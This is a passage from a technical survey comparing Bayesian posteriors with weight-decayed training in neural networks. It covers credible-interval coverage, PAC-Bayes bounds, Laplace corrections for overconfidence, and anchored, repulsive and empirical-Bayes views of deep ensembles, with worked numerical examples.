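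This restricts the theorem considerably. For β = 2, two inputs and a million examples, the network has on the order of 100 weights per layer, far fewer than the number of examples. The width depends on β, which nobody knows in practice. The theorem also truncates the outputs at a known bound on f₀, and its rate includes a factor (log n)^γ with γ above 2. At a million examples that factor is at least 190, which far outweighs the 0.01 from the main term. The theorem therefore shows how the error changes with more data but gives no useful estimate of its size.

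Castillo and Egels (2024), in *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights*, remove the dependence on β by changing the prior. Their networks have width √n whatever the smoothness, and their priors have heavy tails, which penalize an occasional large weight only lightly. A weight of 10 has a negative log density of 51 under a standard normal prior but only 5.8 under a Cauchy prior. The posterior can then favor networks with a few large weights and the rest near zero. Theory supports this kind of adaptation for Gaussian priors only when there is also a prior over the architecture. Weight decay therefore does not represent the prior that gives the adaptive guarantee, because a squared penalty grows much faster with the size of a weight than the negative logarithm of a heavy-tailed density does.

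Most of Castillo and Egels's results are for a posterior computed with the likelihood raised to a power below 1. They recover the ordinary posterior by adding a particular prior on the noise variance. The rates also hold under variational inference with an independent distribution for each weight, although Castillo and Egels caution that this approximation may distort other features of the posterior.

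A fast rate of convergence is no reason to prefer a posterior, because weight decay can reach the same rate without one. *Nonparametric Regression Using Over-parameterized Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (Yang and Zhou, 2023) studies least squares with a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² on a network with one hidden layer. With a suitable λ, the squared error falls as n^(−2β/(2β+d)) up to logarithmic factors, which is the square of Kong and Kim's rate for the unsquared error. The result covers functions with β below (d+3)/2 and bounded labels. It assumes that training finds the global minimum, just as the Bayesian theorems assume exact computation of the posterior. It also allows far more weights than examples, which Kong and Kim's theorem does not.

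### Intervals that contain the truth

Unlike a MAP estimate, a posterior provides credible sets, which are regions that hold, say, 95% of its probability. If the truth is drawn from the prior, a 95% credible set contains it exactly 95% of the time, because the set has a 95% probability of containing the truth given each possible dataset. For a fixed truth, this percentage can be very different. Suppose a quantity has a standard normal prior and we take one reading with noise variance 1. The posterior mean is half the reading, and the 95% interval extends 1.39 to either side. This interval contains the true value 99% of the time if that value is 0, but only 41% of the time if it is 3.

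More data removes the discrepancy in small models. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem states that, with a fixed number of parameters and plentiful data, the posterior approaches a Gaussian centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, credible intervals reach their nominal coverage, and the prior stops mattering. Melev and Kauermann (2025), in *Position: There Is No Free Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that this gives little support to modern networks, which have at least as many parameters as examples. The prior then still matters, and there is no clear guidance on how to choose it. The theorem also requires a single true parameter setting, but swapping two hidden units gives a different setting with the same function.

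Posterior contraction does not guarantee that credible intervals contain the truth. For example, a posterior whose centre misses the truth by ε and whose standard deviation is ε/5 contracts at rate ε, but its 95% interval never contains the truth.

Franssen and Szabó (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for nonparametric regression using Empirical Bayesian neural networks*, prove coverage for a method that treats only the last layer as uncertain. They train a network on half of the data, remove its last layer, and treat the outputs of the remaining layers as fixed features. They use the other half to compute a posterior over the coefficients that combine those features. Credible sets from this posterior contain the true function with the required probability if they are enlarged by a slowly growing factor, and simulations in the paper suggest that a logarithmic enlargement is necessary.

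Franssen and Szabó's theorem assumes, among other things, a known smoothness, a sparse network close to the best possible fit, and nearly uncorrelated features. They explain the last assumption with a network that has an extra single-unit layer just before the output. The network can compute the same function as before, but its last layer now has one feature, so the posterior is one-dimensional and far too confident. Two networks with identical predictions can therefore have very different last-layer uncertainty.

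Approximate posteriors often give unreliable credible intervals in practice. *Confidence Intervals and Simultaneous Confidence Bands Based on Deep Learning* (2024) cites two earlier studies in which 95% credible intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that this failure matters most in regulated settings such as drug trials, where even Bayesian designs must control long-run error rates.

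Covering new labels, as opposed to the true function, does not require a posterior. Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from errors on held-out examples. With 999 held-out examples, the prediction plus or minus the 950th smallest absolute error contains a new label at least 95% of the time, provided the new example comes from the same distribution. This holds for any model, including a single weight-decayed network. The guarantee is an average over inputs, so the intervals may be too narrow for unusual inputs and too wide for easy ones. Melev and Kauermann propose a similar correction for Bayesian predictions. They regard the posterior as a weighting over an ensemble of models and would trust its intervals only after a check of this kind.

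### Bounds on test error

PAC-Bayes bounds, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", limit the error on new examples and do not assume a correct prior. Let P be any distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data, and let Q be any other distribution, which may depend on the data. Write R(Q) for the average error on new examples of a network drawn from Q, and R̂(Q) for its average training error. In a common form of the bound, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n independent training examples, every Q satisfies

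R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √[(KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ)) / (2n)]

With a Gaussian prior of variance s² and Q a Gaussian of variance ρ² around the trained weights ŵ, the divergence for d weights is

KL(Q‖P) = ‖ŵ‖²/(2s²) + (d/2)(ρ²/s² − 1 − log(ρ²/s²))

The first term is the weight decay penalty. The second is zero when ρ = s and grows without limit as ρ shrinks toward 0. A single network has ρ = 0, where the bound is infinite, so the theorem covers only a predictor that draws its weights at random.

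With 50,000 examples, a million weights, s = ρ = 0.2, δ = 0.05 and trained weights of length 20, the divergence is 5,000 and the bound adds 0.22 to the training error, which is a loose but meaningful limit. If the length is 200, the bound adds more than 2, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the noise to ρ = 0.02 makes the second term alone 1.8 million and adds more than 4. But noise as large as the prior usually ruins a trained network, which raises the training error in the bound. A tight bound requires either a network that tolerates a lot of noise in its weights or a prior centred somewhere better than zero, commonly at the random starting point of training.

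The bound for randomly drawn networks extends to their averaged prediction. If the averaged probabilities favor a wrong label, the correct label has at most half the total probability. When each network votes for one label and the majority decides, a wrong decision means at least half the votes were wrong, so the majority's error rate is at most twice the networks' average error rate. For the Brier score, the averaged prediction does at least as well as the random networks do on average.

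The theorem holds for every Q, so approximate inference does not invalidate it, and a poor prior only loosens the bound. As Melev and Kauermann recall, the exact posterior is the distribution that minimises the training loss, summed over examples and averaged over the distribution, plus the divergence from the prior. Arbel and colleagues note that this objective corresponds to a PAC-Bayes bound on the test error, though not necessarily the tightest one. The tightest bounds include an additional factor that weighs the data against the prior. Training with weight decay minimises a similar sum without the noise in the weights. To apply the theorem to the resulting network, a practitioner has to add noise to the weights and measure the training error again.

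### Choosing the prior variance

A posterior also comes with a way to choose the strength of weight decay without a validation set. The modeller picks the prior variance s² that maximizes the marginal likelihood p(D | s²), which is the probability of the training data averaged over weights drawn from that prior.

Averaging over the weights makes it possible to set the strength of weight decay from the training data, which minimising the penalised training loss cannot do. Suppose the data give one noisy reading of each of many weights, with noise variance 0.25. Under a prior variance s², the readings should have a variance of s² + 0.25. If their mean square is 1.25, the marginal likelihood, which averages over the weights, is highest at s² = 1, and the best penalty then multiplies each reading by 0.8. In the penalised training loss, the penalty ‖w‖²/(2s²) falls as s grows, so the lowest loss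 always comes from an infinite variance, which means no decay at all. If the Gaussian's normalising constant is included, the prior density at zero grows without limit as s shrinks, so the joint density is highest at s = 0 with every weight at zero.

For a neural network the average has no closed form. The usual substitute is the Laplace approximation, which gives

log p(D | s²) ≈ log p(D | ŵ) + log p(ŵ | s²) + (d/2) log 2π − ½ log det Λ

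where Λ is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior at the MAP estimate ŵ. (Arbel and colleagues print the last term with a plus sign, but the integral of a Gaussian requires a minus.) The first term rewards a good fit. The others together penalise a model that had to select a small part of its prior to get that fit. Researchers use this formula to set a separate prior variance for each layer, which would take a great many training runs with a validation set.

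Arbel and colleagues also review the objections. The Laplace formula covers one mode, although a network's posterior has many, so it may underestimate the volume of good solutions. Lotfi and co-authors found that it ranked architectures poorly when they all shared one fixed prior variance, and did better once the variances were tuned. A more basic objection is that the marginal likelihood is a product of predictions, p(D) = Π p(yᵢ | earlier examples), including those made when the model had seen almost nothing. A model with a poor prior scores badly on the early examples even if it predicts best after seeing all the data. A validation set measures only the later performance, but it requires holding back data and training once per candidate value.

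Tuning the prior variance does not require a correct prior, but it can only pick the best variance within the family the modeller offers. It also makes the prior depend on the data, whereas PAC-Bayes bounds require a prior chosen independently of the data. If the candidate variances are listed in advance, the bound needs only a small correction. For 100 candidates, its numerator grows by log 100, or about 4.6.

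### Confidence far from the training data

A classifier with ReLU units divides its input space into a finite number of regions and is linear in each. If an input x is multiplied by a growing factor t, the point eventually stays in one region, where the output before conversion to a probability is at + b. Unless the slope a is zero, the probability of one class tends to 1 as t grows. Kristiadi and colleagues credit Hein and co-authors with showing this overconfidence in MAP-trained networks. Stronger weight decay makes the slope smaller, but the limit is the same for any nonzero slope.

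The Laplace approximation can repair this after ordinary weight-decayed training. Kristiadi and colleagues describe the steps for a network with two classes:

1. Keep the trained weights ŵ and treat them as the MAP estimate.
2. Compute H, the matrix of second derivatives of the summed loss at ŵ, and set Σ = (H + I/s²)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. This is the covariance of a Gaussian around ŵ.
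3. For a new input, find the gradient J of the output f with respect to the weights, and treat the output as Gaussian with mean f and variance v = JᵀΣJ.
4. Report the probability σ(f/√(1 + πv/8)), where σ is the logistic function that turns an output into a probability.

Step 4 divides f by a number greater than 1, so the probability moves towards one half and the predicted label stays the same. The matrix H is too large to invert for a whole network. A common approximation treats each layer separately and splits its matrix into two small factors. For a layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others, this reduces the inversion from about 10¹⁸ operations to 2 × 10⁹.

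Applying the Gaussian to just the last layer takes less computation. Eschenhagen, Daxberger and colleagues (2021) do this in *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, treating the earlier layers as fixed features. Far along a ray the features grow in proportion to t, so the mean output grows as t and the variance as t². The ratio in step 4 then approaches a constant. Suppose the output's mean and standard deviation both grow by 0.5 per unit of t. At t = 20 the plain network gives a probability of 0.99995 and the corrected one gives 0.83, which is also its limit. Far out, every network drawn from the Gaussian gives a probability near 0 or 1, and 84% of them favor the same class. The formula in step 4 approximates that share.

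Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig proved a general version of this bound for two classes in an earlier paper. Eschenhagen and colleagues extend it to several classes and to a set of networks with a Gaussian around each, since an ensemble of point estimates remains overconfident far from the data. For two classes, the argument above gives a ceiling of σ(‖w‖/√(πm/8)), where w is the last-layer weight vector and m is the smallest variance in Σ. The ceiling is below 1, but with ‖w‖ = 1 and m = 0.01 it is 0.9999999. More training data shrinks Σ and moves the ceiling closer to 1.

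The repair does not require an exact posterior, but it depends heavily on the prior. In directions that the training data do not determine, H is close to zero, so the variance in Σ is about s². Predictions for inputs far from the training data tend to depend on these directions, so the prior has the most influence where the data provide no check on it.

A richer prior removes the remaining confidence. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) places infinitely many ReLU features along the input line, each with a small Gaussian weight. An input twice as far out activates twice as many features, and the variance grows as t³ instead of t². The ratio in step 4 then falls towards zero as t grows, and the probability tends to one half.

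### Infinitely wide networks

The gap between a posterior and its mode is widest in networks with infinitely many units per layer. Suppose every weight has an independent Gaussian prior whose variance is inversely proportional to the width of its layer. As the width grows, the random function that the network computes approaches a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Neal first derived this for one hidden layer. *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (2021) gives the covariance between the outputs at x and x′ layer by layer, starting from

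K₁(x, x′) = xᵀx′

K₍ₗ₊₁₎(x, x′) = E[φ(z₁)φ(z₂)]

where φ is the activation function and z₁ and z₂ are Gaussian with the covariances from layer l. Exact Bayesian inference then needs only linear algebra on the training set, so none of the guarantees above are lost to approximation. The limit loses something else. Its covariance is fixed before training, so the network cannot learn new features from the data, and Arbel and colleagues cite several studies in which finite networks performed better.

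Weight decay at infinite width selects a different kind of function. *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (2019) shows that, for networks with one input and one hidden layer of ReLU units, fitting the data with the smallest sum of squared weights gives linear interpolation between neighbouring points. A unit with input weight u and output weight a changes the function's slope by |au|, which is also the smallest possible penalty for that unit, as in the two-weight network. The smallest total penalty is therefore essentially the sum of the absolute changes in slope, which favors a few sharp bends over many gentle ones. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) extends the calculation to several inputs.

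The Gaussian process penalises the square of the curvature, which spreads the bending out. *An Infinite-Feature Extension* shows that the posterior mean under its prior is piecewise cubic. For the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), linear interpolation bends only at x = 1 and passes through 0.5 at x = 0.5, while the standard smooth cubic curve passes through 0.69 there.

The two limits also need different priors. Suppose the three points are readings with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the input weights and offsets have a prior variance of 1, and each of the N output weights has a prior variance of 1/N, as the Gaussian process requires. As N grows, the posterior mean at x = 1 approaches 0.77, a sensible compromise between the reading and the prior. For the MAP estimate, the penalty on a unit with output weight a and input weights u, now including the offset, is ½(Na² + ‖u‖²), which is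 at least √N|a|‖u‖. Fitting the data raises the log-likelihood by at most 141 per unit of |a|‖u‖, which is less than the penalty once √N exceeds 141. In a network of more than 20,000 units, the MAP estimate is therefore the zero function.

If the prior variance is 1 for every weight at every width, the penalty stays constant and the network interpolates the data again. But with 20,000 units, functions drawn from that prior have a standard deviation of 141 at x = 1, where the reading was 1.

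## What an ensemble of weight-decayed networks approximates

A network trained with weight decay is at best a single point of the posterior. An ensemble of such networks could recover some of the posterior's spread, but only if its members differ by the right amount, and they are identical when the model is linear.

### Linear regression

Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, analyse linear regression with a Gaussian prior on the coefficients and Gaussian noise on the labels. The squared error plus the weight decay penalty is strictly convex, so it has exactly one minimum. Every member converges to it, whatever its random start or ordering of the examples. An ensemble of a thousand members therefore represents no uncertainty, just like a single member.

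Two changes to the loss turn the members into exact, independent draws from the posterior. First, each member gets its own anchor a, a random draw from the prior, and the penalty pulls the weights towards that anchor instead of towards zero. Second, each member trains on its own noisy copy of the labels, with a fresh draw z of Gaussian noise added to every label. With prior variance s² and label noise variance σ², a member with one weight w minimises

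Σₜ (wxₜ − yₜ − zₜ)²/(2σ²) + (w − a)²/(2s²)

where z has the same variance σ² as the real noise.

Suppose both variances are 1 and the squared inputs sum to 3. The posterior precision is 1 + 3 = 4, so the posterior variance is 1/4. Setting the derivative of the member's loss to zero gives

w = (Σ xₜyₜ + Σ xₜzₜ + a)/4

The first term is the same for every member. The anchor has variance 1, and dividing by 4 reduces its contribution to 1/16. The added label noise contributes 3/16, so the two together give 1/4, as they should. Ordinary weight decay has neither random term, so the variance is 0.

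If a second weight's input is zero in every training example, the data have no effect on that weight. Its posterior is therefore the prior, and in an anchored ensemble member it stays at its anchor.

| Variance across | Weight with data | Weight without data |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1/4 | 1 |
| Weight-decayed ensemble | 0 | 0 |
| Anchored ensemble | 1/16 | 1 |
| Anchors plus noisy labels | 1/4 | 1 |

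The right-hand column matters most for unfamiliar inputs. If a new example has the value 3 for a feature that was 0 in every training example, the posterior adds a standard deviation of 3 to the prediction, while the weight-decayed ensemble adds nothing.

Turning off weight decay would help a little, because a weight with no gradient would then stay at its random starting value, and the members would differ by the variance of the initialisation. A decay of 0.00005 per step shrinks that starting value to 0.7% of its size over 100,000 steps. In a linear model, the starting values are the only source of disagreement between members, so weight decay, which is supposed to act as a prior, removes almost all of it.

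Without noisy labels, no single anchor variance matches the posterior for both weights. A variance of 4 gives the first weight the correct variance, 4/16 = 1/4, but gives the second a variance of 4 instead of 1. The best compromise is 2.5, which leaves a KL divergence of 0.22 between the posterior and the ensemble's distribution. Dwaracherla and colleagues prove a general lower bound on this divergence for anchored ensembles with the correct mean. The bound is zero only when the data are equally informative in every direction.

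### Why deep networks do not collapse completely

Members of a deep ensemble that start from different initial weights can end in different minima, and Gillis and Trappenberg credit Fort and co-authors with showing that high-loss barriers separate these minima. *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) works out how often members reach each minimum. It treats training as gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so the probability that a member ends at a given minimum is the probability that its random start lies in that minimum's basin of attraction, the region from which descent leads there.

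Suppose a penalised loss in one weight has two equally curved minima, with the border between their basins at 1, and the right-hand minimum is lower by 3. The posterior density there is e³, or about 20, times as high, so the right-hand minimum has about 95% of the posterior probability. If the starting weights are standard normal, only 16% of ensemble members start to the right of 1. The other 84% end in the left-hand minimum, which has about 5% of the probability. Doubling the standard deviation of the starting weights raises the 16% to 31%, although Bayes' rule does not involve the initialisation.

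The theorem assumes countably many minima and leaves out the noise from small batches, whereas real networks have continuous families of minima. Wild and colleagues maintain that the dependence on the initialisation persists in real networks. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, argue that batch noise and the number of reachable minima also keep ensemble members different from one another. They cite work by Geiger and co-authors in which an ensemble's test error approaches that of a single network as the number of weights grows, and infer that ensembles of large networks are harder to keep diverse.

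Members in different minima can also compute the same function. In the earlier network where two weights multiply to give a slope, with a measured slope of 4, the penalised loss has one minimum with both weights at 1.73 and another with both at −1.73. An ensemble is likely to find both, but every member predicts a slope of exactly 3, so the ensemble has no spread, while the posterior standard deviation of the slope is about 1. In a larger network, members that differ only by a swap of hidden units add no spread either.

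The collapse seen in linear models also partly occurs in deep networks. Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits whose corner pixels are blank in every training image. The first-layer weights on those pixels never receive a gradient from the data, so weight decay shrinks them towards zero in every ensemble member, whichever minimum it is in. Ink in a corner of a test image then has almost no effect on any member's output.

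### Anchored ensembles

Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, keep the anchors and leave out the noisy labels. Perturbing only the penalty also suits classification, where there is no obvious way to add Gaussian noise to a label. Their procedure for each member is short:

1. Draw an anchor aᵢ for every weight from the prior, a Gaussian with variance sᵢ².
2. Draw the starting weights separately. Starting each member at its anchor is simpler but worked less well.
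3. Train on the full data, with a penalty on the distance from the anchor.

For regression with N examples and noise variance σ², the loss is

(1/N) Σₙ (yₙ − ŷₙ)² + (1/N) Σᵢ (σ²/sᵢ²)(wᵢ − aᵢ)²

and for classification the cross-entropy replaces the squared error and the coefficient becomes 1/(2sᵢ²). With every anchor at zero, this is ordinary L2 regularisation. The ensemble in their experiments has five to ten members, so anchoring costs about as much as any other ensemble of that size.

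Pearce and colleagues analyse the method under the assumption that the likelihood, viewed as a function of the weights, is Gaussian. The members then have the same mean as the posterior, and their covariance is

Σpost Σprior⁻¹ Σpost

The main text of the paper misprints this formula, but the proof in its appendix has it right. If the data reduce the variance in some direction to a fraction r of the prior variance, the anchored ensemble's variance is r² times the prior variance. For the weight in the table, r is 1/4 and r² is 1/16. Since r² is smaller than r except at 0 and 1, the ensemble is too confident wherever the data are partly informative. It is exact in directions that the data either do not constrain or fix completely.

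The formula also exaggerates correlations. In one of their examples with three weights, the correlation between two weights rises from 0.32 to 0.59, while the variance of the first weight falls from 0.95 to 0.49.

An anchored ensemble can reproduce the posterior exactly even when individual weights are uncertain. For example, it does so when two weights each have prior variance 1 and the data precisely determine their sum but nothing else about them. Each weight then has a posterior variance of 1/2, and any increase in one requires an equal decrease in the other.

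Pearce and colleagues argue that ReLU networks have many such weights. Many hidden units are inactive over the whole training range, so their output weights affect only predictions outside it. Other units switch on between the same two neighbouring data points, so the data constrain only a combination of their output weights. In a small network built to show this, the posterior variance of one output weight is 0.169, and the anchored ensemble gives 0.166.

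The Gaussian assumption is the weak step for whole networks. Pearce and colleagues support it by varying one weight at a time in trained networks and plotting the likelihood, which looks roughly Gaussian near the minimum. They also believe that many of the minima are interchangeable copies of each other. Neither point is a proof, so experiments are needed to determine how closely an anchored network ensemble matches the posterior.

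### Tests of anchoring against weight decay

On a housing dataset, Pearce and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the anchored ensemble's predictions and those of the exact Gaussian process for infinitely wide ReLU networks. The divergence fell as they added members and widened the networks. A small gap remained even with 40 networks of 1,024 units.

They also compared unregularised, weight-decayed and anchored ensembles. On a small one-dimensional regression problem, the weight-decayed members converged on nearly the same function, while the unregularised members disagreed but overfitted the data. For a harder test, they trained classifiers on eight of the ten classes in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and then showed them pictures of other things, about which a cautious classifier should rarely be confident. Apart from the accuracy row, the table gives the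 share of predictions made with at least 90% confidence.

| | One weight-decayed network | Five unregularised | Five weight-decayed | Five anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on trained classes | 86.8% | 89.0% | 87.8% | 88.0% |
| Clothing left out of training | 58.4% | 58.1% | 42.9% | 45.2% |
| Colour photographs | 14.3% | 30.1% | 11.5% | 6.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 16.0% | 10.4% | 7.2% | 4.1% |
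| Random noise | 36.4% | 4.5% | 14.3% | 0.6% |

The bottom row fits the linear analysis. Noise images activate pixels that are almost always dark in pictures of clothing, and on these images the weight-decayed ensemble was confident three times as often as the unregularised one. On colour photographs the unregularised ensemble was confident more often, so weight decay does not always make an ensemble more confident. The anchored ensemble was the least confident on everything except the missing clothing classes, which look the most like the training data. On the training data itself, 63.1% of its predictions were confident, against 63.4% for the weight-decayed ensemble, so it was not just less confident in general.

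Results were similar for a classifier of film reviews. On strings of rare words, a single weight-decayed network made confident predictions 32.6% of the time, compared with 7.5% for an ensemble of five unregularised networks, 5.5% for five weight-decayed networks and 0.9% for five anchored networks. These figures measure how cautious the classifiers are, not how accurate their uncertainty is, since a classifier that always gave equal probabilities would make no confident predictions.

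On ten standard regression datasets the evidence for anchoring is weaker. Anchored ensembles had a clearly better negative log-likelihood than published deep ensemble results on the three datasets with almost no label noise, for example 0.37 against 1.18 on a yacht dataset. Deep ensembles did slightly better on most of the others, where they had the advantage of estimating how the noise varies with the input. But a single weight-decayed network with a fixed error bar scored 0.57 on a dataset of building energy use, better than the anchored ensemble's 0.96. Pearce and colleagues concluded that this raised doubts about the benchmark, since a constant error bar should do badly on a test of uncertainty.

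Early stopping, like anchoring, keeps ensemble members near their random starts. In a simulated control task with noisy movements, Pearce and colleagues found that tuning the stopping time of an unregularised ensemble helped somewhat, but the anchored ensemble still did better.

### Ensembles as numerical integration

Anchored ensembles are rare in practice. Researchers more often ask whether an ordinary deep ensemble is already Bayesian, and they still disagree. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes deep ensembles as hardly accepted as a Bayesian method, but *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) treats the members as draws from distinct modes of the posterior and starts sampling runs from each of them to explore the surrounding region.

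*Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2021) makes the best-known case for calling ensembles Bayesian. Wilson and Izmailov start with the integral that defines the Bayesian model average and consider how best to estimate it with only 10 to 100 weight settings. Networks from the same basin make similar predictions, so a second one improves the estimate much less than a network from another basin would. The chosen weight settings don't have to be samples from the posterior, just as the grid points in ordinary numerical integration don't have to be samples from a distribution.

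Suppose the posterior has two basins of equal probability, and for some input the networks in one give "cat" a probability of 0.9 while those in the other give 0.2. Averaging one network from each basin gives the correct answer, 0.55, but averaging a hundred networks from the first basin gives 0.9. A Gaussian fitted around a single trained network has the same problem because it samples from only one basin.

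Wilson and Izmailov answer several standard objections, including that ensembles do not converge to the posterior as members are added. They agree, but note that the Laplace approximation and the usual forms of variational inference do not converge either, yet are still called Bayesian. They place all of these methods on a spectrum and argue for comparing them by how closely each approximates the exact average. They concede that an ensemble is often a poor approximation when the posterior has only one mode, as in linear regression.

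One reply to the objection that ensembles have no prior is that their members are MAP estimates, with L2 regularisation supplying a Gaussian prior. This applies only to ensembles trained with a penalty, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues did not require. It is also harder to defend for ensembles trained with AdamW, because decoupled weight decay is difficult to treat as a prior.

Equal weighting is the weakest point in Wilson and Izmailov's case that an ensemble approximates the Bayesian average. An ensemble counts each member equally, while the Bayesian average weights each basin by its posterior probability. Wilson and Izmailov expect these probabilities to be close, because the members have similar losses and the posterior has a similar shape around each. But a basin's probability is roughly its peak density times its volume, and in a large network tiny differences in loss or width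 can change either factor enormously. With 50,000 examples, a gap of 0.0002 in the average penalised loss is a gap of 10 in the sum, which makes one peak e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as high as the other. With a million weights, a basin that is only 0.001% wider in every direction has about 22,000 times the volume. If one basin predicts 0.9 and another 0.2, and the first has that advantage, the correct average is about 0.9, but the ensemble gives 0.55.

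An ensemble can approximate integration over the posterior if the posterior has a huge number of basins and training finds ones whose predictions are typical of the whole. No theorem guarantees that, so the claim depends on comparing ensembles with samples from the true posterior.

### Adding repulsion or noise

D'Angelo and Fortuin take the lack of convergence more seriously and change the training rule to repair it. They imagine a cloud of members with density ρ and move each one in the direction

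∇log p(w | D) − ∇log ρ(w)

The first term is ordinary training with an L2 penalty. The second pushes ensemble members away from crowded regions, and the members stop moving once ρ equals the posterior.

The single weight from the linear example shows how this prevents collapse. Suppose the members have a Gaussian distribution with variance v around the posterior mean. A member at distance d from the mean feels an inward pull of 4d from the first term and an outward push of d/v from the second. The two balance when v = 1/4, which is the correct posterior variance, whereas without the push v would shrink to zero.

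Since ρ is unknown, D'Angelo and Fortuin estimate it from the members, using a kernel k(wᵢ, wⱼ) that is large when two members are close together:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + ε[∇log p(wᵢ | D) − Σⱼ ∇k(wᵢ, wⱼ) / Σⱼ k(wᵢ, wⱼ)]

Here ε is the step size and the gradients are with respect to wᵢ. The ensemble converges to the posterior only as the number of members goes to infinity. Five members give a very crude estimate of a density in a million dimensions.

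Repulsion between weights can also fail because distant weights can give the same function. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore tried repulsion between the members' outputs on a batch of training inputs. In a one-dimensional regression problem with two clusters of data, plain ensembles and weight-based repulsion both missed the uncertainty in the gap between the clusters, while output-based repulsion came close to the exact answer from HMC.

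Results on images were mixed. For networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, output-based repulsion raised the AUROC for recognising handwritten digits as unfamiliar from 0.958 to as much as 0.971. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs, it lowered the AUROC from 0.843 to about 0.79, and the plain ensemble outperformed every other method. Both comparisons use the entropy of the averaged prediction as the uncertainty score. Weight-based repulsion had little effect on the CIFAR-10 AUROC, which was 0.832 to 0.838.

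Wild and colleagues agree that plain ensembles do not sample the posterior, and call the method "not a Bayesian procedure in any commonly accepted sense of the word". They also show that repulsion is not the only remedy. It is enough to add random noise to each training step:

w ← w − ε∇U(w) + √(2ε) ξ

where U is the summed loss plus the penalty ‖w‖²/(2s²) and ξ is a fresh standard normal draw for each weight. This is Langevin dynamics, an established sampling method. In the linear example, the noise spreads the weight until its variance is 1/4, apart from a small error that vanishes with the step size. The members never interact, so an ensemble trained with a genuine L2 penalty and the right amount of noise would sample the posterior, provided that training ran long enough.

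In practice, training does not run long enough for noise to move members between minima. Wild and colleagues compared plain ensembles, ensembles with noise, and ensembles with both noise and repulsion on eight regression datasets. By average negative log-likelihood, the plain version was best on three, the noisy one on three and the one with both on two. They explain this with a 20-member ensemble on a toy loss with 2,000 minima. Sixteen members each ended up alone in a minimum, in almost the same place under all three methods. Noise makes a member jitter within its basin but rarely carries it into another, and repulsion has little effect when the members are already far apart.

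*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which applies deep ensembles to forecasts of the El Niño climate cycle, similarly summarises the literature as showing that ensembles do not converge to the posterior and that schemes that do converge fail to beat them. The paper also stresses that under the negative log-likelihood, as under the Brier score, the averaged prediction never scores worse than the members' average score. For example, if two members give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their average loss is 1.20, while the loss of the averaged prediction is 0.69. Because this holds for any set of members, beating the average member is not evidence that an ensemble resembles a posterior.

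Some fields have nevertheless adopted repulsion. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), a particle physics study, trains ensembles with a repulsive term between the members' outputs and a weight decay term for a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1. It divides both terms by the number of training examples, as is correct for a loss averaged over examples.

### A prior learned from the data

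Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, reach the opposite conclusion from Wild and colleagues. They claim that a deep ensemble performs exact Bayesian averaging, under a prior that training learns from the data. Their argument has three steps:

1. Suppose a prior puts all its probability on weight settings that have the same likelihood. Bayes' rule multiplies each setting's prior probability by the same number, so the posterior equals the prior.
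2. Now choose the prior by maximising the marginal likelihood, as in the tuning of a prior variance, but allow any distribution at all. The best choice puts all its probability on settings that reach the highest possible likelihood.
3. If every member of an ensemble is such a setting, then equal point masses on the members are an optimal prior. By step 1 they are also the posterior, and the ensemble's average is the exact Bayesian average.

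The proof is correct and does not contradict Wild and colleagues, who fix the prior in advance. But step 3 holds only if every member reaches the maximum likelihood. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues therefore define ensembles as the result of maximum-likelihood training without weight decay.

Weight decay breaks this condition. In the linear example, the penalty moves the weight to three quarters of its maximum-likelihood value. In a deep network, members with the same penalised loss can have different likelihoods, because one may fit the data better with larger weights. If two members have average training losses of 0.0100 and 0.0102 on 50,000 examples, the first has 22,000 times the likelihood of the second. With equal prior masses, the exact Bayesian average would then consist almost entirely of the first member. A prior that favoured the second member by 22,000 to 1 would restore the equal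 average, but it would no longer maximise the marginal likelihood, and there would be no other reason to choose it.

Training without weight decay does not always meet the condition either, because the likelihood may have no maximum when a classifier can separate its training data perfectly. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues assume that the maximum exists, which holds if the weights have a fixed bound.

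They also concede that such priors can be said to "trivialize Bayesian inference", since the posterior is identical to the prior. A prior made of five point masses excludes every function except the five that training found, so further data could only shift weight among those five. The theorem also holds for any number of members, so a single network at the maximum of the likelihood, with a prior that puts all its probability on that network, satisfies every condition and is as exactly Bayesian as the ensemble.

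## Exact posterior sampling compared with weight-decayed training

Measuring how well an ensemble of trained networks approximates the posterior requires samples from the posterior itself. Izmailov and colleagues obtained them for a realistic image classifier in 2021 by running HMC on 512 Google TPUs, which are processors built for neural networks. They meant HMC to be a reference for evaluating methods that need less compute, and did not propose it as a practical method.

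### The reference experiment

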